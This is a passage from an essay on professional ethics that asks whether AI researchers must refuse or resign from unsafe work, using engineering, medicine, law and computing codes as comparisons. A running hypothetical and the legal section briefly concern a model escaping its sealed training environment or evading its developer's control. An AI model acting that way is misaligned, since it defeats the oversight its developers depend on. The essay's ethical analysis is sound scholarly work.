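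NASA officials on the call challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior manager then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

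Boisjoly had told his employer, and the client had heard the engineers' objections on the call, so he had done most of what the NSPE code requires. He had not notified "such other authority as may be appropriate". The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch did not know Thiokol's engineers still opposed it. One of those officials might have delayed the launch if told, but Boisjoly would have had to reach them overnight, bypassing both his own managers and NASA's. If he had resigned that evening, the launch would almost certainly have gone ahead. McDonald's refusal did not stop it either, but it meant he did not vouch for a launch he thought unsafe. Both men later testified to the commission about how the decision was made.

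### Doctors who must refuse and must stay

Medical codes of ethics forbid certain acts, even when an employer or a government orders them. The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted the Declaration of Tokyo in 1975. It forbids doctors to condone torture, take part in it, supply instruments or knowledge for it, or be present while it happens. The American Medical Association has a similar ban. Both associations also forbid doctors to take part in executions, including lawful ones.

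The AMA spells out what counts as taking part in an execution. A doctor must not prescribe the drugs, choose the injection site, monitor the prisoner's vital signs or give technical advice. She may relieve his suffering while he awaits execution, and she may certify his death after someone else has declared him dead. Without such a list, a doctor who only watched the heart monitor could tell herself that only the person who injects the drug takes part.

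Suppose a guard asks Amira, a prison doctor, to confirm that a prisoner can withstand more beating. She must refuse, and the World Medical Association also expects doctors to document and report torture they learn about. If the guards injure the prisoner, she may treat him when this is in his interest, but the American Medical Association's code forbids treating him so that the beating can continue. Working inside the prison, she may find it hard to tell which of these she is doing.

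Amira also has a duty not to abandon her patients. The AMA requires a doctor who stops treating a patient to give enough notice for the patient to find another doctor, and to help transfer the care where appropriate. Prisoners cannot look for another doctor. If Amira resigns overnight, there may be nobody to treat them or record their injuries. She can meet both duties by refusing the guard's request and continuing to care for the prisoners. Staying becomes harder to defend if the prison leaves her no real medical work and uses her only to make torture look respectable.

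Doctors have sometimes stopped an act by refusing to take part in it. In February 2006 two anaesthetists who were due to monitor the execution of Michael Morales in California withdrew hours beforehand, after learning that they might have to intervene if he woke up. The state then failed to find a licensed professional willing to give the injection on the terms a judge had set, and postponed the execution. The anaesthetists did not have to leave their hospitals or their profession in order to refuse.

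Medical boards can take away a doctor's licence, a heavier sanction than most engineers face, but the law may protect a doctor who breaks the profession's ban on taking part in executions. In 2007, North Carolina's medical board announced that it might discipline doctors who took part. State law required a doctor to be present at executions, and in 2009 the state's supreme court ruled that the board could not punish doctors for taking part, so the board could no longer enforce the professional duty, although the duty remained.

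### Directors who resign over a concern

Auditors and lawyers take concerns up to a company's board, where directors already sit. Under Provision 8 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council publishes for listed companies, directors who have concerns about the company's management or the running of the board that they cannot resolve should have them recorded in the board's minutes. A non-executive director (one with no management job in the company) who resigns with such concerns should give the chair a written statement to circulate to the board.

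If one of the paint manufacturer's non-executive directors objects to the decision not to inform the environment agency, she should first have her objection recorded in the minutes. If she then resigns, her statement goes to the other directors, who have already heard her objection. The company doesn't have to show the statement to shareholders, although they normally receive a departing auditor's statement. US rules are closer to those for auditors, because a company that files with the SEC must disclose a director's resignation over a disagreement and publish any letter she wrote about it.

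The UK provision does not specify when a director should resign. It is also weakly enforced, because a listed company may depart from it by explaining why, and a director who leaves without a statement faces no set penalty. She has stronger legal reasons to act while she remains on the board, because she has a duty to exercise reasonable care and to promote the company's success, and a court can disqualify an unfit director for up to 15 years.

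### How the duties compare

| Profession | Trigger | Act required | Must the person leave? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors (international code) | Actual or suspected illegal conduct by a client | Raise it with management, then the board; decide whether to do more | Not automatically; withdrawal is one option | Discipline by the professional body or regulator |
| Lawyers (Rule 1.16) | Client persists in using the lawyer's services for crime or fraud | Refuse to help and withdraw | Yes, from the client, unless a court orders otherwise | Reprimand, suspension or loss of licence |
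| Lawyers (Rule 1.13) | Known violation likely to injure the organisation substantially | Take it to higher authority, up to the board if necessary | No | Same as for Rule 1.16 |
| Engineers (NSPE) | Overruled judgement that endangers life or property; substandard plans | Notify employer or client and other appropriate authorities; refuse to sign substandard plans | From the project, if the employer or client insists on substandard plans | Discipline by the NSPE for members; licensing action for those with a licence |
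| Doctors (WMA, AMA) | Request to take part in torture or an execution | Refuse; continue or hand over patients' care | No | Expulsion from an association; possible loss of licence |
| Directors (UK code) | Unresolved concerns about the board or management | Have them minuted; non-executives write a statement if they resign | No | Company must explain a departure from the code |

Most of these professions require their members to refuse to act improperly themselves, and most also require them to escalate the problem. Doctors need not escalate before refusing, because the ban on taking part in torture applies from the start. The professions differ more over disclosure. Engineers must notify an appropriate authority when lives are at risk, while lawyers may keep silent even about a danger they are permitted to reveal.

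Few of the rules require anyone to leave an employer. The clearest duties are to withdraw from a client or a project. In-house lawyers are the main exception, because Rule 1.16 covers them too and their employer is their only client. An in-house lawyer can stay if refusing one task is enough to comply with the rules, but if representing the company at all would break them, she has to withdraw, which means giving up her job. Under a similar rule, Ingrid would have to refuse to start the training run and tell her superiors about the missing safety checks. She would have to resign only if she could not stay at the company without taking part in the wrongdoing.

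## What do the computing codes ask of AI researchers, and who enforces them?

Ingrid doesn't need to belong to a professional body to train models. If she joined one, it would probably be a computing society, and three large ones have codes that would cover her work. Two are international societies based in the United States, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The third is BCS, the British Computer Society. ACM and the IEEE's Computer Society also published a joint code for software engineers in 1999.

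| Code | Must a member report danger? | Must she refuse unsafe work? | Must she leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM (2018) | Yes, and whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act | Her own ethical judgement decides | Not mentioned |
| ACM and IEEE Computer Society (1999) | Yes, to appropriate people or authorities | She must not approve software without good reason to think it safe | Not expressly, but she must avoid organisations in conflict with the code |
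| IEEE | Yes, promptly | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| BCS (2022) | Yes, to her employer or client | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Reporting, refusing and leaving

The ACM code (2018) obliges computing professionals to report any sign of a risk in a system that might lead to harm. If leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". The same passage warns that "capricious or misguided" reports can themselves do harm, so professionals should assess the situation carefully first. Ingrid could easily meet that condition, because she can name two unfinished checks and the company rules that require them. A colleague with only a bad feeling about the new model would have to find out more, but the code does not specify how much evidence is enough.

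The code also calls for extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them often while people use it, or else not deploy it. This rule is written as if the danger starts when a system goes into use. Ingrid worries that the model might escape its sealed environment during training, months before any release, so only the general duties to report risks and avoid harm clearly apply to Friday's run.

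The code makes a professional's own ethical judgement the final guide in deciding whether to work on an assignment. A researcher can cite this when she declines to start a run she thinks is unsafe. But a colleague who sincerely thinks the run is safe can cite the same sentence when he starts it in her place, so the sentence permits refusal without requiring it.

ACM's exception to confidentiality is wider than the accountants' rules on illegal conduct. It covers evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's own rules or the code, provided the professional discloses it only to appropriate authorities. Skipping the two checks breaks the company's rules, so Ingrid could report it to a public body without breaching the code. Her employer could still sue her, because ACM is a private society and cannot release her from a contract.

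The joint code, which appears on the web as the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, is stricter. Software engineers "shall" approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and passes appropriate tests. The evaluator whose manager wants last year's results recorded as a pass would therefore have to refuse. It is less clear whether starting a training run counts as approving software. Like the engineers' code, the joint code requires disclosure of dangers to the public. It also forbids managers to ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code or to punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns.

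One clause of the joint code comes close to a duty to resign, but it would be hard to base such a duty on this clause alone. It tells software engineers to avoid associations with organisations "in conflict with this code". Read literally, this would require Ingrid to leave a company that regularly skips safety checks. However, the code qualifies its duties with the words "as appropriate", and its preamble warns against using single clauses in isolation or treating them as a test of acceptable conduct in every situation.

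Members of the IEEE promise to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment, and not to retaliate against people who report violations of the code. The promise to disclose doesn't specify whom to tell or what to do if nobody listens.

The BCS code (2022) demands the least. A member whose professional judgement conflicts with her employer's instructions must point out the likely risks and consequences, but the code leaves open whether she may then carry out the instructions. She may disclose confidential information only with her employer's permission or when legislation requires it, although she has a responsibility to support a colleague who in good faith raises a concern about danger. The code governs the conduct of the individual, not the ethics of the employer, so working for a reckless company would not in itself be a breach.

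### What a society can do to a member

Suppose Ingrid starts the run on Friday and a colleague complains to ACM. Under ACM's enforcement procedure as of 2022, it can sanction her only if she is a member, and the colleague must normally complain within 180 days. The chair of ACM's ethics committee may decline the complaint, for instance because another organisation has a more substantial interest or a government is already investigating. If the chair finds a breach and Ingrid disputes the penalty, she can have a hearing before ACM's Council, where three-quarters of all Council members must vote against her.

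ACM's penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include suspension and bans from its conferences or publications. Unlike a doctor who loses her licence, Ingrid could keep working after ACM expelled her. A publication ban might hurt an academic more, but some of the main machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, do not belong to ACM.

The IEEE can also suspend or expel a member, according to its *Member Conduct Committee*. However, its reporting line accepts only reports about the IEEE's own business and activities. The IEEE advises members with concerns about their employers to consult the employer or seek their own counsel. Ingrid would have promised the IEEE that she would disclose dangers, but she could not have reported this one to it. The BCS can also expel members, and it requires them to report any breach by another member to it immediately.

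According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under its 1992 code, but "It didn't happen a lot", said Don Gotterbarn, who led the rewriting of that code. In 2018, ACM aimed to talk to people and help them repair any harm.

If ACM disciplined an AI researcher for staying on unsafe work, the public might not find out. ACM keeps its proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, although it may announce the outcome to its members. Such a case would also be hard to bring because ACM's code does not require anyone to leave. The complaint would have to concern something the researcher did or failed to do, such as keeping quiet about the missing checks. If Ingrid objected in writing and then started the run anyway, she would have met her duty to report, but the committee would have to decide whether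 starting it broke the much vaguer duty to avoid harm.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

A code with weak penalties could still be useful if reading it changed what people decide. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was built on ACM's code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions in each of 11 situations, or answered that they were unsure. Most of the situations came from dilemmas developers had described in an online forum.

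Seeing the code of ethics made no significant difference in any situation, for either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code and 21 of the 56 who had not were willing to build software that evades a test.

All 19 students who later mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had declined to build the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. *Ethics in decision making* (2022), from the research review site It Will Never Work in Theory, cautions that the sample was very small. Students who follow such news may also care more about ethics to begin with.

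The experiment shows less than its title suggests. The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the researchers measured only what the code's text added to that message. With groups of this size, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants read the code once, alone, and risked nothing by their answers, whereas Ingrid would be citing it to a manager who wants the run to start. Studies of other occupations have had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical decisions where people had a code.

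Many developers never read the code. Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that ACM had one. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the experiment, among other studies, as evidence that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, suggests this may be because such codes often lack guidance people can act on. ACM's code gives Ingrid the duty to report, but no sequence of steps like the one Marta follows under the accountants' code.

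### Oaths, licences and a single profession

An oath is the mildest of the stronger measures that have been proposed. In 2018 Microsoft raised the idea of a Hippocratic oath for programmers in its book *The Future Computed*. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, adapted a modern version of the doctors' oath for people who work on AI. An oath would let Ingrid tell her manager that she had made a public promise before she took the job. But the people most willing to start the run can decline to swear a voluntary oath, and those who do swear it can break it if there is no penalty.

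In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) argue that AI development should become a profession with a binding code. They argue that society would be better off if all developers refused unethical work, but most don't refuse because they may lose their jobs to someone who will do the work. Similarly, a company that slows down for ethical reasons may lose to its competitors. They think the solution has to start with developers, because no company would gain an advantage from unethical work if none could find people willing to do it.

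A shared code is supposed to do this in two ways. It would protect a developer who refuses, since she would only be following her profession's known rules, and a colleague would be unlikely to take her place, since the same rules would bind him. Strümke and colleagues take medicine as their model. They accept that AI also needs legislation, but argue that laws arrive too slowly and cannot forbid everything that might be misused without holding back progress. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), doubts that AI development is enough like medicine for the model to apply.

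A code alone would probably not stop colleagues from taking on work that a researcher refuses. The anaesthetists' refusal held up the Morales execution only because the state needed a licensed professional and could not find another. A training run has no such requirement, so Ingrid's manager can give the task to anyone who knows how to start it. To get the protection that Strümke and colleagues describe, AI researchers would probably need licences as well as a code, and a law that reserves certain work for licence holders.

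Attempts to license software engineers in the United States had little success. Texas began licensing them in 1998, but ACM opposed licensing as premature in 1999. The national council of licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and the council dropped it in 2019. Most software jobs do not require a licence, so developers had little reason to get one.

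To make a licence compulsory, lawmakers would have to define who needs one. ACM's code is meant for anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way", which is far too broad for a licence. Requiring a doctorate would leave out Jacob Coxon. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to include the engineers who run the data centres and the managers who set the deadlines.

Any entry requirement would make it harder for self-taught researchers to enter the field and for people from other subjects to move into safety research, and would keep some of them out. Large companies could more easily pay for their staff to qualify than small ones could. They also employ many of the experts who would write the exam and sit on the disciplinary board, so the profession might adopt standards that suit its largest employers. In the worst case, a board close to the companies could punish a researcher for disclosing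 a danger and take no action against colleagues who kept quiet about it.

Companies could also move the work to a country that requires no licence. Medicine faces the same problem, and the World Medical Association has responded with declarations that apply to doctors whatever their national law permits. But a doctor has to be near the patient, whereas a researcher can start a training run in another country from her desk. And if AI systems take over more of the research, companies will need fewer people whose refusal could delay the work.

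A government could avoid some of these difficulties by licensing one act instead of a whole occupation. It could forbid training runs above a certain size until a licensed engineer certifies that the safety checks are complete, much as engineers seal building plans. Most researchers would not need a licence. If the engineer responsible for Ingrid's run refused to sign, the manager would have to find another licence holder, who would also risk losing the licence by signing falsely. The company could still look for the most lenient engineer, as companies can shop around for an auditor, so the rule would work only if somebody checked the certificates and punished engineers who signed false ones.

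## Do the reasons behind these duties apply to AI researchers?

A licensing law could require AI researchers to refuse some work. Without one, they have a duty to refuse only if there is some other reason for it. Writers on professional ethics usually give four reasons why a professional must sometimes refuse or leave work. First, society has granted the profession a monopoly and expects restraint in return. Second, outsiders rely on the professional's name. Third, she can see dangers that they cannot. Fourth, if she carried on, she would share the blame for someone else's wrongdoing.

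Three people at Ingrid's company can serve as test cases. Ingrid, the capability researcher, has orders to start the training run on Friday. Tomas, a safety researcher, is still finishing the two missing checks. Helen writes the safety report that the company will publish with the new model, the kind of work David Robinson was responsible for at OpenAI.

### The bargain with society

In an article from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the sociologist Erin Cech says engineering has a monopoly on whole areas of knowledge and practice, and owes something in exchange. She also found that engineering students at four institutions cared less about their responsibilities to the public as their education went on. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers, Deborah Johnson, a professor of applied ethics, believes engineers have signed a social contract, because whoever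 builds technology also builds society.

Johnson's point about influence applies well to AI researchers, but the idea of a bargain with society does not. Society has not reserved model training for them or let them discipline one another, and their high pay comes from employers competing for them. If governments have made any bargain over frontier AI, they made it with the companies, so the companies would owe something in return.

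The bargain is a doubtful explanation even of engineers' duties, since most engineers in US industry have no licence. If it were the only source of those duties, an unlicensed engineer who approved a dangerous machine would have broken no professional duty.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

The bargain is most complete in medicine, and *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that AI development fits this bargain poorly. The paper responded to at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI, many of them close to those of medical ethics. A European Commission expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt thinks AI development lacks four features that help such principles work in medicine.

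One is a common aim. Doctors work for the health of the patient and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no patient, and their company, its customers and the people its systems affect may want different things. Mittelstadt thinks the developers' main duty is to shareholders. Hospitals also have to balance their budgets, but strict regulation limits what they can do to patients for the sake of money.

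Medicine also has a long history of defining good practice, and some of its worst failures led to more exact rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi doctors' experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses in the United States. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable history. They are also further from the people they might harm, and Mittelstadt cites research linking such distance to unethical behaviour.

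Third, AI development lacks proven methods for turning principles into decisions, such as the ethics committees, hospital policies and past cases that guide doctors. Reasonable people understand words such as "fairness" in incompatible ways, so two developers may both endorse fairness and not discover that they disagree until they have to build something.

Finally, doctors are held to account. Patients can sue them for malpractice, and a medical board can end their careers. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that merely having a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

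Mittelstadt asks whether published principles will change how companies build AI. He does not argue that developers have no obligations. Without a disciplinary board, Ingrid can more easily start the run without facing consequences, but starting it could still be wrong. The lack of a common aim is a more serious problem for the idea of a professional duty, because it is hard to say what Ingrid owes as an AI researcher if AI researchers have no shared purpose.

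His argument also covers much more than frontier AI, including software for criminal sentencing and insurance. Ingrid's company has already turned "prevent harm" into two specific checks, and she doesn't need to settle what fairness means to see that they are unfinished. But the rule belongs to the company, which can waive it, whereas a hospital cannot waive its patients' right to refuse an operation.

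Mittelstadt's remedies include licensing the developers of high-risk systems, but he also warns that treating AI ethics as a matter of individual conduct directs attention to unethical people and away from unethical organisations. He finds it unacceptable that the public should have to rely on developers' personal convictions, especially when acting on them often requires great personal sacrifice. This is a good argument for regulating the companies. Until someone regulates them, individual researchers still have to decide whether to refuse or leave unsafe work.

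### A duty without a licence

Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, reject the idea that engineers' duties come from a bargain with society. If engineers accepted a code only in return for high income and prestige, they would have little reason to care about its details, because the public hardly notices which code they adopt. Early codes also contained rules that the public might well have disliked, such as a ban on supplanting another engineer. Luegenbiehl and Davis think a code is better understood as a "contract between professionals" who want to serve the same ideal, which for engineers is something like making safe and useful objects.

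They apply this to Robert Lund, the head of engineering at Morton Thiokol who dropped his objection to launching *Challenger*. If engineers had no shared rule that safety comes first, an engineer could object to a dangerous design only as a private person, and her employer could treat her qualms as a defect, much like a tendency to make errors. A shared rule lets each engineer refuse as an engineer and expect support from the others. Strümke and colleagues want the same protection for AI developers. To justify an exception for himself, Lund would have had to appeal to his own interests or Thiokol's. He could not accept that excuse from other engineers without undermining a practice he had good reason to support.

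On this view, Lund's duty did not depend on a licence or an oath. According to Davis in *Ethics and engineering*, Lund committed himself to the profession's code when he claimed to be an engineer, even if he never promised to follow it.

The argument works only if engineers generally do what the code requires, whether or not they have read it. Otherwise the code is "a dead letter", and an engineer has to rely on private judgement. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that Lund's engineers had unanimously recommended against the launch, which suggests that engineers at Thiokol did generally act as the code requires.

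It is much less clear that AI researchers have such a practice. If Ingrid refuses and a colleague starts the run without hesitating, he has probably not broken any understanding among researchers. Signing the petition for "pacing the frontier" did not commit anyone to refuse a task. In *The profession of engineering*, Davis (1998) holds that a certain kind of knowledge marks an occupation, and that a commitment to use it in certain ways marks a profession. AI researchers have the knowledge but so far show little sign of a shared commitment.

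AI researchers could still create a professional duty to refuse or leave unsafe work by acting on it, without waiting for a government to license them. Starting would be hard because the first researchers to refuse would take the risk without the protection of an established practice.

### Relying on someone's name

Of the three people at Ingrid's company, Helen is the most like an auditor, because customers and regulators rely on her report and most of them cannot repeat the tests.

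In *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, Dent (2018) bases an obligation on this kind of dependence. He cites two researchers who filed 42 records requests in 23 US states about predictive software that governments used in making decisions. Only one jurisdiction could explain the algorithms and how they were developed. Some of the others cited agreements with vendors, but many seemed unconcerned. Since the people who buy and use such systems usually can't assess them, Dent thinks those who have the information must be clear, honest and forthcoming with it.

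Unlike an independent auditor, however, Helen is describing her own employer's product, and her readers know it. In this respect she is closer to the finance director who prepares a company's accounts. Readers can allow for some bias in what she writes, but not for a missing fact they have no way of discovering.

Their reliance gives Helen a duty to make the report accurate, which is different from a duty to make the model safe. Suppose Ingrid starts the run on Friday and Tomas finishes the checks a week later. If Helen's report states this plainly, she has done what her readers' reliance requires, even though the report made the run no less dangerous. If her manager deletes the passage, she should try to have it restored and refuse to issue the report without it. If the company keeps deleting such passages, she should stop writing its reports, much as an auditor withdraws when she can't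 get the evidence she needs. She would have to resign only if the company had no honest work for her.

Ingrid has little of this duty, because hardly anyone outside the company knows who starts its training runs. A famous researcher might have more of it if investors or recruits took her presence as a sign that the company was careful. Tomas falls in between, because if the company cites its safety team as proof of its caution, he is partly vouching for it by staying, even if he never signs anything.

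### Seeing what others cannot

Some dangers are visible only to people with specialist knowledge. Dent describes software that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The records showed this pattern only because hospitals generally put those patients in intensive care, which reduced their risk. Without treatment, they were at higher risk than other patients. Anyone who used the prediction to decide which patients could safely go home might have sent away some of those in most danger, and a good accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

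Professional responsibilities require judgements that only people with the relevant knowledge can make, according to *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*. Davis (2010) includes this kind of responsibility among the nine senses he lists in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, because having a skill can give a person a responsibility to use it. He also considers a bystander who could save a drowning child with little risk or sacrifice but does nothing. She does not cause the death, because the child would have drowned even if she had been elsewhere, but we still hold her responsible for it.

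Ingrid is in a similar position when she learns that the two checks are unfinished. She should warn her superiors, because she can do so with fairly little sacrifice. The comparison does not show that she must resign, which would be a much greater sacrifice, and resigning quietly would not warn anyone. Specialist knowledge therefore mainly supports a duty to speak up.

The canteen cook would also have to speak up if he overheard that the alarm did not work. But nobody expects him to look for faults in it, and he could not interpret the test results if he saw them. Looking for faults is Tomas's job, so if he avoids running a test because he would rather not know the result, he fails in a duty that the cook does not have. Ingrid's duty to look is weaker than Tomas's, but she could hardly excuse herself by refusing to read his messages.

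Experts can miss dangers too. Google built a service that estimated the spread of flu from people's searches, and its researchers first reported 97% accuracy against official figures. Dent writes that in later flu seasons its predictions were more than double the official figures. Mittelstadt writes that there may be no single person who fully understands an AI system, and that faults can rarely be traced to one member of a team.

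Davis rejects ignorance and "many hands" as general excuses. People can take responsibility for outcomes they did not foresee and that nobody can trace to them, and the law already holds some people liable for harm that was not their fault. Tomas's team could take responsibility in this way for keeping the model inside its sealed environment. But they would have this responsibility only if they took it on, so this cannot explain why researchers who never did so would have the same duty.

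### Sharing in someone else's wrong

Complicity is the reason that bears most directly on leaving, because someone who leaves stops contributing. But complicity requires that somebody is doing wrong. If it is reasonable to start the run without the two checks, Ingrid is not complicit in anything, whatever she fears.

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that the ways of being involved in other people's wrongdoing differ morally. Their 2017 précis of the book defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. Someone who overlooks a wrong without contributing to it may be less than complicit.

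Whether Ingrid commits the wrong or only contributes to it depends on what the wrong is. If it is harm the finished model causes next year, she contributes from a distance. If it is recklessly starting the run, she carries it out herself, and Lepora and Goodin would regard her as a wrongdoer alongside her manager.

They also offer a rough formula for the blame a contributor deserves, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, gives as:

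blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the person acts voluntarily, knows she is contributing and knows that the act is wrong. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Contribution depends on factors such as how essential her part is, how close it is to the harm and whether it can be undone. Shared purpose is how far she wants what the wrongdoers want.

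Suppose the badness of the harm is 10, Ingrid's responsibility is 0.9, her contribution is 0.3 and she does not share a harmful purpose. Her blame is 2.7. A cook with the same knowledge but a contribution of 0.01 has a blame of 0.09. If Ingrid's manager threatens to dismiss her, her responsibility might fall to 0.6 and her blame to 1.8. Her blame would reach zero only if she had no real choice, like a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. The numbers are invented and nobody could measure them, but the formula shows that someone who knowingly and voluntarily contributes to harm is to blame even if they meant no harm.

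According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that someone who intentionally takes part in a joint wrong is accountable for what the group does, even if their own contribution makes no difference. On his view, even if those who took part in the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War had no effect on the number of deaths, they have a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa does not have. If Kutz is right, Ingrid cannot clear herself just by pointing out that a colleague would have started the run.

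*Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* extends Kutz's principle to anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm, whether or not they succeed in contributing to it. On a broad reading of "participates", this could include the company's accountants and perhaps its kitchen staff. That breadth would make the principle less useful for working out what AI researchers in particular owe.

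Tomas's case is harder, since his work is meant to prevent harm. But safety work can also help a company sell its models. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, note that techniques for making AI systems behave as people want have arguably been crucial to the systems' commercial success. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They also report an argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that preventing small accidents may increase the danger, because accidents could persuade the public to support a ban on risky research.

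The commercial argument gives Tomas a reason to ask what his work is for. A better test of whether the model can escape does less to help the company sell the model than a technique that makes it more useful to customers. The argument about accidents is weaker, because accidents may never lead to a ban, and Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely in the hope of a ban.

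Tomas's position may have another problem. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* argues that a person can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the organisation they work for. If the company works on the principle that deadlines override safety checks, Tomas's job is to run tests that cannot stop anything, however well he runs them.

Lepora and Goodin allow that complicity can be the lesser evil. An aid agency may have to give supplies to a warlord because people will starve if it leaves. They think the agency should admit that it is contributing to a wrong, even if staying is justified. Tomas could admit the same about his work, which would be more honest than claiming that a safety researcher cannot be complicit.

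### When someone can no longer do the job

*The Ethics of Resigning* (1999), by the ethicist J. Patrick Dobel, gives a different account of when people should leave public office. Dobel argues that officials promise to meet the obligations of their office, which presumes that they can keep promises, are competent to do the work and can be effective. If any of these fails, the official has a strong moral reason to resign. The standard view was that officials who morally disagree with a policy must resign rather than take part in it, and usually should oppose it publicly. Dobel thought such resignations were not typical. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) used a separate set of criteria, from Dobel's book *Public Integrity*, for US diplomats weighing resignation.

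Dobel's account applies most clearly to Tomas. If managers repeatedly start training before he has finished his checks, he can no longer do what he took the job to do, even if his tests are excellent. Helen is in the same position if she can't publish an accurate report. But Ingrid can still start the run, so competence and effectiveness alone give her no reason to leave, and her reason has to come from complicity.

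Unlike public officials, who make their promise to the public, Tomas made his to a company, which could change his duties. Dobel's reasoning would apply more strongly if the company had told the public that it would not train a model until Tomas's team had checked it. Tomas would then know that the public was relying on a promise he could not help the company keep.

Effectiveness can also become an excuse for staying. *Ethics and Resignation*, by Ryan, cites an essay by J. C. Thomson on why many American officials who thought US policy in Vietnam was wrong did not protest more forcefully. Thomson wrote that they tended to stay silent on the current issue so that they could be "effective" later. If Tomas never uses his influence for fear of losing it, he isn't being effective in Dobel's sense.

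### A professional duty or ordinary morality?

Suppose the canteen cook knew everything Ingrid knows, and the manager asked him to start the run. If starting it is wrong, he must refuse for the same reason she must. Ingrid faces this choice more often because of her work, but her duty to refuse is still ordinary morality applied to a dangerous job. If she also has a duty to leave because staying would contribute to the wrong, the same is true of that duty.

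Unlike the cook, Helen has a duty to readers who rely on what she wrote. She took on this duty when she wrote the report, and her manager can't release her from it because she owes it to people outside the company. That makes it a professional duty, even though no licensing body or disciplinary board enforces it. Tomas also has a professional duty to look for danger competently and report what he finds. Both duties mainly require them to be honest and to warn others. They become reasons to withdraw or resign when the company makes honest work impossible.

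Ingrid's duty to refuse could also become a professional duty in the way Luegenbiehl and Davis describe. If capability researchers came to rely on one another not to start a run before its safety checks were complete, a colleague who took her place on Friday would let the others down.

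## How unsafe must the work be, and how sure must the researcher be?

Researchers could rely on one another in this way only if they agreed on when a colleague should refuse. Auditors, lawyers and engineers settle much of this in advance, because their duties usually arise from something other people can verify, such as a broken law, a false statement or an overruled safety judgement.

Ingrid knows from Tomas's test records that the two checks are unfinished. Nobody knows whether the model would escape during the run, because the checks are meant to find that out. If she had to refuse only when she was sure of an escape, she would almost never have to refuse. She could be certain by Friday whether she had to refuse if the duty instead began when her company skipped a check it had promised to make.

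The older codes also require different degrees of certainty for different acts. An auditor must start asking questions on suspicion alone, while a lawyer must refuse to help only if he knows the client's plan is criminal or fraudulent. An AI researcher's duty to refuse or leave might begin when her employer breaks the law or its own safety framework, when a manager overrules a safety decision, or when she herself concludes that the work is too likely to end in catastrophe.

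### A broken law

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its strictest rules apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model evades its developer's control.

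The text of New York's RAISE Act published by the State Senate also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for all three laws.

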